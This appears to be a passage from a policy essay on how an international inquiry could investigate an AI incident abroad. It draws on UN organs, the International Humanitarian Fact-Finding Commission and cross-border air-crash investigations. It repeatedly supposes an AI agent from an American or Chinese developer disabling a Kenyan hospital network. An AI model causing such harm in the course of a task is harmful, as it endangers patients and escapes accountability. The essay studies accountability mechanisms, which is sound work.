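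The Council used this power in December 1946, when it unanimously sent a commission to investigate violence along Greece's northern border. The commission had authority to work in Albania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia as well as in Greece. In 1947 it left a smaller group to continue the investigation, but the three northern states refused to admit the group. Lawyers still disagree about whether a decision under Article 34 obliges a state to admit investigators, but in practice such missions have depended on the state's consent.

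In the Security Council, any nine votes are enough for a procedural decision, such as adding an item to the agenda. A permanent member can veto any other decision. The Charter does not specify which rule applies to an investigation, but at the San Francisco conference in 1945 the great powers argued that each of them should be able to veto one, because it could begin a chain of events that ended in enforcement. In 1959 the Council's president ruled that a proposal for a subcommittee on Laos was procedural, and the subcommittee went ahead despite a Soviet vote against it. However, Laos had itself asked for UN help, and the ruling remains an isolated precedent.

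A veto can also end an inquiry already under way. In 2017 Russia blocked the renewal of a team that the Council had created to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. By then the team had blamed Syria's government for several attacks.

Permanent members of the Security Council do not always need the veto to block an inquiry. In March 2023 Russia proposed an international commission to investigate the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea. Only Brazil and China joined Russia in voting for the proposal. The other 12 members abstained, so it failed although no member voted against it. Several of the abstaining members argued that Denmark, Germany and Sweden were already investigating. After an AI incident, the host state could make the same argument as soon as one of its own agencies had opened an investigation.

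### Why the duty to abstain rarely applies

The Charter partly prevents states from judging their own case. When the Council acts under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes and includes Article 34, a party to the dispute must abstain. Britain did so in 1947, when the Council considered its complaint that mines in Albanian waters had killed British sailors. The rule has since almost disappeared from practice. Lawyers usually date the last clear example to 1960, when Argentina stayed out of a vote on Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine, although Norway argued that it should have abstained.

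A state can avoid the duty by calling the matter a "situation" rather than a dispute, or by denying that it is a party. Either argument would be easy to make after an AI incident. The American government could say that the hospital's complaint is against a private company. To make the duty apply, the affected state would first have to accuse the United States of something, such as failing to supervise the developer or refusing compensation. Doing so would probably make American officials less willing to help.

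The larger problem is that the duty to abstain applies only under Chapter VI. To compel access, the Council must determine that there is a threat to the peace and act under Chapter VII. It has interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly, applying it in 2014 to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. But a party to the dispute may vote under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto an investigation that it would have to admit. It may have to abstain only on a Chapter VI investigation, which it could refuse to admit.

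### What the Council compelled in the Hariri inquiry

The Security Council can do a great deal when its permanent members agree. On February 14, 2005, a bomb in Beirut killed Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, and 21 others. At the Council's request, the Secretary-General sent a small team led by Peter FitzGerald, an Irish police officer. FitzGerald reported within weeks that the Lebanese investigation was seriously flawed, partly because the authorities had moved vehicles from the scene, and recommended an international inquiry.

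In April the Council unanimously created a commission of investigation under resolution 1595. Lebanon had agreed to it beforehand. The commission could see all the evidence the Lebanese authorities held, collect more, interview anyone in the country and travel freely.

Syria, whose troops and intelligence services had dominated Lebanon for years, was less helpful. The commission's first head, the German prosecutor Detlev Mehlis, reported in October that Syrian officials had cooperated in form but not in substance, and that several had tried to mislead him. The Council responded by unanimously adopting resolution 1636 under Chapter VII. The resolution required Syria to detain anyone the commission considered a suspect, let the commission decide where and under what conditions to question Syrian officials, and imposed travel bans and asset freezes on suspects. The sponsors dropped an explicit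 threat of sanctions against Syria itself to win Russian and Chinese support. Syria bargained over the venue for several weeks, and in December five of its officials answered questions at UN offices in Vienna.

A similar mandate would suit an AI incident. The Council could require the host state to seize a developer's logs before the company deleted them, preserve the exact model version and produce the engineers for interviews. The commission's most useful evidence also came from companies, since investigators used telephone records to reconstruct the attackers' mobile phone networks. Even with compelled cooperation, the case was not fully resolved. An international tribunal that took it over convicted one man in absentia in 2020 and two more on appeal, but its trial judges found no direct evidence of Syrian involvement. The Council also imposed these duties on a state that had no veto and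 few allies willing to use one on its behalf.

### Organs that can investigate but cannot compel

The General Assembly can discuss almost any international matter and create subsidiary bodies to examine it. No state has a veto. Recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Since 2022 the Assembly has met automatically after each veto in the Security Council, so the affected state could make its case there.

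After Soviet vetoes stopped the Security Council's work on Greece in 1947, the General Assembly created its own committee. Albania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia refused to let it in, so it spent several years observing the border from the Greek side. In 2016, when the Council again could not act, the Assembly created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria for future prosecutions.

The investigation into the death of Dag Hammarskjöld has depended on evidence held by national governments. Hammarskjöld was Secretary-General when his plane crashed in 1961 near Ndola, in what is now Zambia. The General Assembly revived the inquiry in 2014, and since 2017 the Tanzanian judge Mohamed Chande Othman has asked governments to search their intelligence and military archives. He judged it almost certain that states held important records they had not disclosed, and he has complained of inadequate responses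 from Britain, South Africa and the United States. The Assembly has renewed his mandate several times but cannot order anyone to open an archive.

The Secretary-General can act fastest, because he can start a fact-finding mission without a vote. In 2022, after an explosion killed about 50 Ukrainian prisoners of war at Olenivka, in Russian-held Ukraine, both Ukraine and Russia asked for an investigation. Secretary-General António Guterres said he had no authority to conduct a criminal inquiry but could send a fact-finding mission. He appointed one in August, then disbanded it in January 2023 because it had no guarantee of safe access to the site. Even a government that invites the UN may withhold some evidence. Pakistan requested the inquiry into the 2007 assassination of Benazir Bhutto, its former prime minister, and the investigators reported that senior officials had obstructed their access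 to military and intelligence sources.

The Human Rights Council has 47 elected members and can create a commission of inquiry by a simple majority of those voting. Its commissions have often had to work from outside the country concerned. An AI accident falls within the Council's remit only if it raises human rights issues, for instance because a host state neglected its duty to protect life or health from a company's conduct. No member has a veto, but members still face political pressure. In October 2022 they voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against even debating a UN assessment of abuses in China's Xinjiang region.

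### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, can appoint any person or organisation to carry out an enquiry or give an expert opinion (Article 50 of its Statute). It has used this power only a few times. In a case about mines in Albanian waters, three naval experts visited the coast and concluded that lookouts would have noticed anyone laying a minefield there. The Court relied on their work when it held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines.

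Britain also refused to produce some of its naval orders in that case, on grounds of secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it. The Court can ask a state for documents, but its Statute provides only for taking formal note of a refusal. A government that classified a developer's model as a security secret could hope for similar treatment.

Getting a case before the Court is harder. Only states can be parties, and both must have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, during a case brought by Nicaragua, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Without such acceptance, the affected state would need a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over the dispute, or the host state's agreement to this particular case. If it found a treaty, it could ask for an early order to preserve evidence, like the one The Gambia obtained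 against Myanmar in 2020 in its genocide case.

The General Assembly or the Security Council could instead request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, which requires no state's consent. This would be a poor way to establish contested facts. In 1923 the Court's predecessor declined to advise on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia, partly because Russia would not take part and the judges doubted they could establish the facts without it.

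### If an agent disabled a hospital network abroad

If an AI agent run by an American or Chinese developer disabled a hospital network in Kenya, the Kenyan government could ask any of these bodies to find out why.

| Organ | Decision needed | Can the host state block it? | Access in the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, Article 34 | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Yes, unless it accepts that it is a party to a dispute | By consent, in practice |
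| Security Council, Chapter VII | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Yes | Compulsory |
| General Assembly | Two-thirds of states voting | No | By consent |
| Secretary-General | His own decision | No | By consent |
| Human Rights Council | Majority of members voting | No | By consent |
| International Court of Justice | An order of the Court, in a case within its jurisdiction | Yes, by not accepting jurisdiction | The Court can request evidence but cannot seize it |

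Kenya's best first move would be to invite the Secretary-General to send a team to Nairobi. That needs no vote, and Kenya can consent to a mission on its own territory. The team could copy the hospital's servers and interview its staff within days. It could also write at once to ask the developer to stop deleting logs, which in the first month matters more than any resolution.

From then on, the developer's nationality would matter. An American company could agree to share records, as OpenAI did with METR, unless its government objected. The UN would have to negotiate the questions and redactions, much as METR did. A Chinese company would have more difficulty, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A UN fact-finding team may not count as either, but few companies would share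 data with one without asking Beijing first.

If the developer refused, Kenya could seek a General Assembly resolution, and it might win one because many states that buy AI systems from abroad have reason to want the precedent. A large majority would make a refusal more embarrassing for the host state, though gathering the votes could take months. The Security Council would be quicker if its permanent members agreed, but agreement looks unlikely. When the Council discussed AI on September 23, 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Still, an inquiry into one accident is far more limited than a regulator, and Washington or Beijing might accept one to clear a company's name or calm a crisis.

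## How has a standing fact-finding commission fared when states must accept it first?

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC) has been available to investigate violations of the laws of war since 1991, but no state has requested an enquiry under the procedure governments created it for. It has completed two investigations outside that procedure. No member of the Security Council can veto its work, but both sides in a conflict must accept the Commission, and at least one has usually had a reason not to. Before it existed, states that wanted an enquiry had to set up a temporary commission for each incident. The best known investigated a Russian attack on British fishing boats in 1904.

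### The Hague rules of 1899 and 1907

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the Russian lawyer Fyodor Martens proposed requiring states to submit some factual disputes to an international commission. Romania, Serbia and Greece led the opposition, fearing that stronger powers would use inquiries to interfere in their affairs. The conference settled for recommending that states submit such disputes.

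The recommendation covered only disputes over facts "involving neither honour nor vital interests". Governments kept this condition in the revised convention of 1907 (text reproduced by the Permanent Court of Arbitration). Each government could decide for itself whether its honour was at stake, and almost any serious incident gives a government grounds to think so. The two sides had to agree to set up a new commission for each dispute. They promised to supply it with information only "as fully as they may think possible", and they could do what they liked with its findings.

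### Dogger Bank

In October 1904 Russia, at war with Japan, was sending its Baltic fleet to the Far East. The fleet's commander, Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky, heard rumours of Japanese torpedo boats off Norway and sailed a day early, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*. In the early hours of October 22, on the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, his ships fired on trawlers from the English port of Hull for ten to twelve minutes. They killed two fishermen, wounded six and sank one boat.

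British warships shadowed the Russian fleet, and London newspapers called for war. The attack plainly touched the honour of both countries, so the Hague recommendation did not apply. Both governments agreed to an inquiry because the alternative was war. Russia was in no position to fight a second naval enemy. Britain was Japan's ally but did not want to join its war, and France, which was friendly with both sides, pressed them to settle. Russia had the fleet stop at Vigo in Spain and put several officers ashore, according to British Sea Fishing's *The Dogger Bank Incident*. The danger of war had receded before the inquiry heard its first witness.

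Thirty-four days after the attack, on November 25, the two governments signed an agreement in St Petersburg to set up a commission of five admirals. One each came from Britain, Russia, France and the United States, and those four chose the fifth, an Austro-Hungarian. The agreement went further than the Hague rules by having the admirals decide who was responsible and how far each person was to blame.

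The commission sat in Paris. Each government submitted a statement of facts in January, and neither had changed its story, according to the Timaru Herald's *Original Stories Adhered To* (1905). The Russians maintained that they had fired on two torpedo boats and, after noticing the fishermen, had to keep firing to protect their battleships. The admirals then heard fishermen and Russian officers in person. Rozhestvensky, who had given the order to fire, was on his way to Asia with the fleet and never appeared, so the commission had to rely on his written report.

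Choate's *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (1905), a dispatch from the American ambassador in London, contains an English translation of the commission's findings. The admirals traced the attack to an event five hours earlier, when the *Kamchatka*, a transport ship that had fallen behind with engine trouble, fired on a Swedish vessel and then radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides. Rozhestvensky estimated that these boats might reach him at about one in the morning. Around then, his lookouts saw a green rocket, a routine signal among the trawlers, and then an apparently unlit vessel heading towards them. Another Russian division had met the same trawlers shortly before, examined them with a searchlight and sailed on.

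A majority of the admirals concluded that there had been no torpedo boats, that opening fire was not justifiable, and that Rozhestvensky was responsible. The Russian admiral, Fyodor Dubasov, dissented but joined the others in finding that the fishing boats had done nothing hostile. Several shells had hit one of the fleet's own cruisers, the *Aurora*, so the commission suspected that the lookouts had mistaken it for an enemy. It admitted that it could not determine why the ships had continued firing to port.

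The admirals bargained over the report's wording. Papers Past's *The North Sea Outrage*, a New Zealand newspaper article from April 1905, describes how the British admiral, Lewis Beaumont, wanted the text to state that Rozhestvensky "had no right to fire". Dubasov threatened not to sign. Beaumont and his American colleague gave way after the commission's French president intervened. The commissioners ended their report by declaring that its findings cast no discredit on the military qualities or humanity of Rozhestvensky or his men. This declaration is hard to reconcile with the other findings, but it made them easier for Russia to accept.

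The president read the report aloud in Paris four months after the attack, and Russia paid about £65,000 in compensation. The Spectator (1905) praised the admirals for assigning responsibility correctly while allowing for the circumstances.

Dogger Bank is good evidence that a voluntary inquiry can work, but the conditions were unusual. Britain, the affected state, had the world's largest navy, and Russia, the state under suspicion, badly needed the dispute to end. Kenya could not put similar pressure on Washington or Beijing if an AI agent disabled one of its hospitals. The evidence at Dogger Bank was also more durable. Shell holes and fishermen's memories lasted the 34 days it took the two governments to sign an agreement, but some AI activity logs would be gone by then.

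In 1907 governments drew on this experience to expand the rules on inquiry from six articles to 28. They promised to use their domestic law to make witnesses appear. But inquiry remained voluntary, and states set up only a handful of further commissions, nearly all of them about ships. After losing the First World War, Germany agreed to one such inquiry, into the 1916 sinking of the Dutch liner *Tubantia*. The commission concluded in 1922 that a German submarine had torpedoed the liner, rejecting Germany's claim that it had fired that torpedo at a different ship ten days before the sinking.

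### How Article 90 works

A commission that already exists can start without weeks of negotiation over its members and rules. States provided for one in 1977, in Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that strengthens the Geneva Conventions' protection of victims of international armed conflicts. Some governments wanted every party to the Protocol to be subject to the Commission automatically. The Soviet bloc and many developing countries objected, and the negotiators settled on an opt-in system. The Commission could not begin work until 20 states had accepted it, which took until 1991, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*.

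The Commission has 15 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The accepting states elect them every five years. Switzerland, as depositary, keeps the treaty's official records and is due to organise the next election in the last quarter of 2026.

A state that joins the Protocol accepts the Commission only if it also deposits a separate declaration with Switzerland, and the declaration binds it only towards other states that have made one. *The International Humanitarian Fact-finding Commission*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), includes a model declaration in which a government recognises the Commission's competence "in relation to any other High Contracting Party accepting the same obligation". When both sides have made the declaration, either can request an enquiry into an alleged grave breach or other serious violation without seeking the other's consent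 again.

In any other case the Commission needs the consent of all the parties concerned. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Commission's role* explains that a government can accept the Commission for a single conflict, but the other side must also agree. Only a party to the conflict can request an enquiry, which excludes charities, companies and victims' families.

Seven people conduct each enquiry, five from the Commission and one appointed by each side. None may be a national of a country in the conflict. They invite both sides to present evidence, and may also seek evidence themselves and visit the site. Both sides can see and challenge all the evidence. But Article 90 gives the investigators no power to compel witnesses to testify or open archives. If the investigators cannot obtain enough evidence, the Commission must state the reasons. The side that requests the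 enquiry pays the costs in advance, and the accused side reimburses up to half, although the ICRC notes that the parties can agree on other arrangements.

The Commission reports its findings and recommendations to the parties. It may publish the findings only if all the parties ask it to, so the accused state can keep them secret. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes the aim as defusing political accusations by offering governments a confidential alternative made in good faith. Confidentiality may suit two governments trying to settle a dispute, but it would be a serious defect in an AI investigation, because other hospitals using the same agent would not learn what had gone wrong.

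### Which states have accepted the Commission

In autumn 2025 the IHFFC told the UN General Assembly's legal committee that 78 of the Protocol's 175 parties had accepted its competence, most recently Andorra and Honduras. That is about 45% of the parties, but the system covers a much smaller share of possible disputes because both sides must have accepted.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so it cannot make the standing declaration. China has been a party since 1983 but has not accepted the Commission. It was not on the list of accepting states that a British minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 2000), and it has made no declaration since.

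Russia inherited the Soviet Union's 1989 declaration accepting the Commission, but later withdrew it. In October 2019, President Vladimir Putin told parliament that the Commission was effectively defunct and had no Russian member, although Russia paid annual fees, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Seeks to Abandon Geneva Conventions Victim Protection Clause* (2019). He also said that "unscrupulous states" were increasingly likely to abuse its powers for political purposes. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the withdrawal of the declaration to Protocol Additional* (2019) added that most parties to the Protocol had never recognised the Commission, and that Russia could still cooperate with it case by case.

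Some of these complaints were accurate. The Commission had never conducted an Article 90 enquiry, though Russia had not requested one in nearly 30 years. The fear of political abuse is less persuasive, because Russia could have prevented the Commission from publishing its findings.

Russia easily withdrew its declaration accepting the Commission. Switzerland received Russia's note on October 23, 2019, and informed the other governments a week later. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2019) mentions no notice period, whereas a state that leaves the Protocol itself must wait a year, and longer if it is at war. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine 28 months after withdrawing. Ukraine had accepted the Commission in 1990, so it could have requested an enquiry without Moscow's agreement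 if Russia's declaration had still been in force. The Commission offered its good offices (help as a neutral intermediary) in 2022, with Germany's support, but no enquiry followed.

### Kunduz

At 2:08 a.m. on October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship began firing on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that belonged to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The gunship fired 211 shells and killed at least 42 people, according to MSF's *Kunduz hospital attack*. There were 105 patients and 140 staff in the hospital that night.

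Four days later MSF called for an investigation by the Commission. MSF could not start one itself, but the Commission offered its services to the American and Afghan governments. Neither had made a declaration under Article 90. Even if both had, Article 90 would not have applied, because it covers international conflicts and this was an internal war between the Taliban and the American-backed Afghan government. The Commission's former president Frits Kalshoven wrote in *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* that it considers itself able to work in internal wars if the parties agree, and that no government has objected.

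When MSF released its own review in November, it was still waiting for both governments to consent. They never did, so the Commission could not act. Because silence had the same effect as a refusal, neither government had to announce or defend one.

MSF's review used evidence from inside the hospital, including staff accounts of the attack. It could not establish why the crew had fired, because the American military held the cockpit recordings and the orders. Hugging Face was in much the same position after the July 2026 break-in. The American military investigated its own attack and in April 2016 published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages. The report concluded that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a nearby Taliban-held building after a series of human errors and equipment failures. The military disciplined 16 people and described the attack as unintentional. Its explanation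 may well be correct, but MSF continued to ask for an independent investigation, and no outsider has been able to check the military's account against the complete record.

### Luhansk

The Commission's first investigation began with a different kind of request. On April 23, 2017, an explosion destroyed an armoured vehicle of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) near Pryshyb, in the part of Ukraine's Luhansk region that Russian-backed separatists controlled. It killed a paramedic and injured the two other people on the patrol. The OSCE, whose members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, was monitoring the conflict.

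According to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's *Report*, Austria, which then chaired the OSCE, suggested using the Commission. The OSCE and the Commission signed a memorandum and a separate agreement for this case, and the Commission assembled a team and sent it to Ukraine. Article 90 allows the Commission to offer good offices as well as conduct enquiries, and the Commission classed this mission as good offices. Both Russia and Ukraine had accepted its competence at the time, but neither had requested an enquiry. The OSCE could not request one because it was not a party to the conflict.

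The team interviewed witnesses and examined the vehicle, the site and the injuries. It arrived so long after the explosion that some evidence may have disappeared or deteriorated. According to the OSCE's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Independent Forensic Investigation*, the team still established with "reasonable probability" that the vehicle had hit a Russian-made TM-62M anti-tank mine, probably laid only a day or two earlier. The team thought the monitors were unlikely to have been the intended target, because they rarely used the track and had planned the patrol late. It also found that anyone who had recently laid such a mine there had violated humanitarian law, because civilians were known to use the road.

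The OSCE (2017) used the headline of its press release to announce that its mission "was not targeted", although the finding was only that targeting was "unlikely". The published summary does not identify who laid the mine, and the type of mine could not settle the question because both sides had mines of that type. The OSCE was still able to publish the main findings. Under Article 90, publication would have required the consent of every party to the conflict.

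The Commission did something similar for Poland in 2024, after Israeli forces attacked a World Central Kitchen aid convoy in Gaza and killed seven people, including the Polish citizen Damian Soból. Israel has never joined the Protocol. The Commission delivered a report to the Polish government, which approved of it. In its account to the UN, the Commission mentions no cooperation from Israel. Even with the report, Poland still lacked evidence that Israel held. Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *Gaza 'humanitarian catastrophe' undermining support even in 'pro-Israel' nations*, reports that in August 2026, after Israeli military authorities had closed their own case, Poland was still asking Israel for explanations and for materials that Polish investigators had requested.

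### Is voluntary acceptance to blame?

Kalshoven called the Commission a "Sleeping Beauty", a nickname that Braverman (2026) still cites in *Fact-Finding in International Law*. Critics see its inactivity as the predictable result of asking states to volunteer. Governments that expect to fight wars or face accusations have the least reason to accept its jurisdiction, and those that do accept can withdraw, as Russia did. The Commission therefore tends to lack jurisdiction where people most need it, and in the Kunduz case its members could only wait for an answer.

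Supporters reply that the Commission costs little to maintain and can offer its help within days. *Fact-finding in the age of distrust* (2026), an article on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog, presents the Commission as potentially vital for restoring respect for humanitarian law when governments contest basic facts. The Luhansk mission supports part of this argument, because the OSCE needed credible outside experts and the Commission could provide them without waiting for diplomats to agree on a new body. A government that has refused advance consent can also change its mind after an incident, when a finding may suit it.

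The critics are right about Kunduz, but voluntary acceptance is not the only obstacle. From 2014 to 2019, while war continued in eastern Ukraine, Russia and Ukraine had both accepted the Commission. Ukraine accused Russia of taking part in the war and sued it in other international forums, but never requested an enquiry into Russian conduct. Article 90 suggests some likely reasons. Russia denied being a party to the conflict, so it would probably have disputed the Commission's competence. Ukraine would also have had to advance the money for an enquiry whose results Russia could keep secret. States also have alternatives that produce public reports. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* (2025) observes that human rights bodies now set up most fact-finding inquiries, including a growing number about armed conflicts.

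Confidentiality was supposed to make the Commission easier to accept, but after more than three decades fewer than half the Protocol's parties have accepted it. An AI commission that copied the rule could attract equally few members and produce findings that nobody else could use. Publishing by default might deter some governments from joining, but it would give the others a reason to request an inquiry.

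The Luhansk approach would be easier to copy for AI. A hospital, a cloud provider or an affected state could sign an agreement with a standing group of experts and share whatever evidence it held. In Luhansk, the OSCE already had the wrecked vehicle, the surviving witnesses and a monitoring mission in the area, yet the team could identify the mine but not the person who laid it. An inquiry that had only a hospital's servers to work from would have similar trouble identifying who was responsible.

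## How are air, sea and nuclear accidents investigated across borders?

A state that joins the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, promises to investigate serious accidents to foreign aircraft on its territory. The treaty has 193 parties, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, so aviation has largely avoided the refusals to join that left the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission without work. But the state where the accident happened usually runs the investigation itself, even if its own armed forces shot the aircraft down. Shipping also relies on national investigators. In nuclear safety, foreign experts come only if the government invites them.

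### The steps of an air accident investigation

Article 26 of the Convention covers accidents that involve death, serious injury or a serious technical defect. The state where the accident happens, called the state of occurrence, must open an inquiry, let the state of registry send observers, and give that state the report. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, has added detailed rules in an annex. States can depart from most of these rules if they notify ICAO, but ICAO's *Annex 13* (2020) makes clear that they cannot depart from the three duties in Article 26.

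Suppose an Indian airline leases an American-built, Irish-registered airliner, and it crashes in Kenya. Kenya must protect the wreckage and promptly notify India, Ireland, the United States and ICAO. Its accident investigation authority, which must be independent of the aviation regulator, appoints an investigator-in-charge with unrestricted control over the wreckage and the flight recorders.

India, Ireland and the United States may each appoint an accredited representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. The representatives can visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, help read the flight recorders and join the discussions about causes. They must give Kenya all the relevant information they have, and they may not reveal findings without its consent. A country that only lost citizens in the crash has far weaker rights. It may send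 an expert to the site and will receive the final report, but until then it sees only progress updates and the facts that Kenya has approved for release.

Kenya may delegate all or part of the investigation to another state or to a regional organisation, if both sides agree. If Kenya neither investigates nor delegates, the other three states can ask to take over, with Ireland first in line. If Kenya doesn't answer within 30 days, the state that asked should go ahead with the information it has. Silence therefore counts as permission, whereas in the Kunduz case it had the same effect as a refusal. However, under a note to the rule, the new investigator does not necessarily gain any right to the site, the wreckage or other evidence in Kenya.

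The participating states comment on a draft before publication. Under the edition of Annex 13 in force since November 2024, they have 30 days, or 60 if they ask for more time, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by IATA, the airlines' trade association. If Kenya rejects a comment, it should append the comment to the report. Kenya must publish the final report as soon as possible, within twelve months if it can. If it takes longer, it must issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash. This duty to publish is the reverse of the Fact-Finding Commission's confidentiality rule.

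The whole procedure depends on the no-blame rule. An investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and it must stay separate from any proceedings over blame or liability. To encourage people to speak openly, the Annex restricts how witness statements, cockpit voice recordings, investigators' internal analysis and draft reports can be used outside accident investigations. A court can obtain them only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. States must never release cockpit audio to the public. These rules don't give pilots immunity, since prosecutors can run their own inquiry at the same time.

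These rules work well after ordinary crashes, when nearly every government involved wants to know what failed. They came under more strain in the four cases below, because a government had something to hide or people suspected it did.

### Korean Air Lines 007

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Alaska to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officials claimed to have proof that the airliner was on an American spy mission, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release*. Soviet divers found the flight recorders that October, but the Kremlin denied having them for years, The Moscow Times reported.

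ICAO's governing Council set up its own fact-finding investigation within weeks. Without the recorders, the investigators could only list hypotheses about why the aircraft had left its route. They learned more about the interception because they had records of radio traffic. NZPA-Reuter's *No bid to identify plane* reported in February 1984 that ICAO's experts had found no evidence that the Soviet side had tried to identify the aircraft. ICAO also amended its rules on the interception of civil aircraft, so even an incomplete investigation had some practical value.

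After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin released the recorder transcript along with reports by the KGB and the defence ministry, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). In December 1992 the ICAO Council decided to finish the investigation and asked for the original tapes, which Russia handed over in January 1993. French laboratories decoded them while experts from Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States watched and took part. ICAO's small team also visited those four countries and met three of the divers.

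The investigators checked the tapes for tampering and compared them with other records before relying on them. According to ICAO (1993), the aircraft had held a constant magnetic heading from soon after take-off until the attack. Either the crew had left the autopilot in the wrong mode, or they had switched to the navigation system when the aircraft was already too far off its route for the system to take control. Nothing suggested that the crew knew they were off course. Soviet commanders had assumed that the airliner was an American reconnaissance plane. But the investigators also found that ground control had told the fighter pilot to flash his lights to attract the crew's attention, which complicates the experts' 1984 conclusion.

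The ICAO Council was considering the completed report by June 1993, six months after reopening the case. The Soviet Union and then Russia had held the tapes for more than nine years, and they survived in a military archive. An AI developer's logs might last only weeks.

### MH17

On July 17, 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people, 196 of them Dutch. Ukraine was the state of occurrence, but Russian-backed separatists held the crash site, and Russia soon blamed Ukraine for the attack. Within a week Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands.

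Delegation made the investigation more credible, but it could not give investigators access to the crash site. The separatists gave the flight recorders to Malaysian officials, and British specialists extracted the data. The Dutch began to recover wreckage only in November. In October 2015 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that a Buk surface-to-air missile, launched from somewhere within an area of about 320 square kilometres, had exploded beside the cockpit. The Board also found that Ukraine had had sufficient reason to close the airspace beforehand. Ukraine had to accept this unwelcome finding from an investigation it had delegated, which is good evidence that delegation can make an investigation independent.

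The Board followed the no-blame rule and did not say who had fired the missile, which left that question to other bodies. In July 2015, 11 of the 15 Security Council members supported a resolution to create an international tribunal, but Russia vetoed it. Dutch prosecutors, working with four other countries, then brought a case in a Dutch court, which convicted three men of murder in absentia in 2022.

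Australia and the Netherlands also used Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, under which the ICAO Council decides disputes between member states. Every state accepts this procedure when it joins, and no state has a veto. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had breached its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This was the Council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between governments. Russia, which had walked out of the proceedings in 2024, appealed to the International Court of Justice. The Council could decide the case without Russia's cooperation because Dutch and other investigators had spent years gathering evidence that did not depend on Russia.

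### PS752

On January 8, 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied this for three days and then admitted it. Because the plane crashed in Iran, Iran led the investigation into its own military's attack.

The Annex requires the investigating state to have the flight recorders read out without delay, but French specialists could not download them until July. Canada had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, but it had no automatic right to an accredited representative, only to an expert with limited access. Iran's final report of March 2021 attributed the shootdown to an air defence operator who mistook the departing airliner for an incoming threat because his missile launcher was misaligned. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report offered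 no evidence for this account and did not explain why the military had fired. A separate Canadian team, working without access to the evidence, found no sign of premeditation but blamed Iranian authorities for recklessness and incompetence.

Iran's explanation may be true, but its civilian investigators depended on what the military told them, and no foreign expert could check it. Iran carried out most of the formal steps, including publishing a report and allowing foreign participation in the recorder read-out. An AI treaty that only obliged states to investigate and publish could produce the same result, particularly if the developer was a military contractor.

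### Ryanair 4978

The fourth case was a diversion rather than a crash. On May 23, 2021, Belarusian air traffic control falsely told the crew of Ryanair flight 4978, flying from Athens to Vilnius, that there was a bomb on board. The aircraft landed in Minsk, where police arrested the opposition journalist Roman Protasevich and his companion.

The ICAO Council sent its own fact-finding team under Article 55, which lets it investigate obstacles to air navigation at a member's request. The team did not need Belarus to delegate anything, but it could not compel anyone to cooperate. Belarus supplied some material but withheld other evidence and did not produce the controller who had spoken to the crew. In January 2022 the team reported that the bomb threat was deliberately false but that it could not attribute the threat to any person or state.

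By then the controller had left Belarus. The team interviewed him abroad, and he described how a security officer in the control room had directed events. In July 2022 the Council concluded that senior Belarusian officials had been behind the false threat, and condemned Belarus. The controller had given investigators, from outside the country, information that the government would not provide. A former engineer at an AI developer could do the same, but could not lawfully take months of agent logs or the model itself.

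### What ICAO changed in 2026

ICAO has since tried to address the problem of states investigating themselves. In March 2026 its Council adopted an amendment to Annex 13 that takes effect in November 2028. ICAO cited concerns about recent accidents linked to suspected unlawful interference. In some of these cases, governments had ended the safety investigation or transferred it to other organisations, and the final report was late or never appeared.

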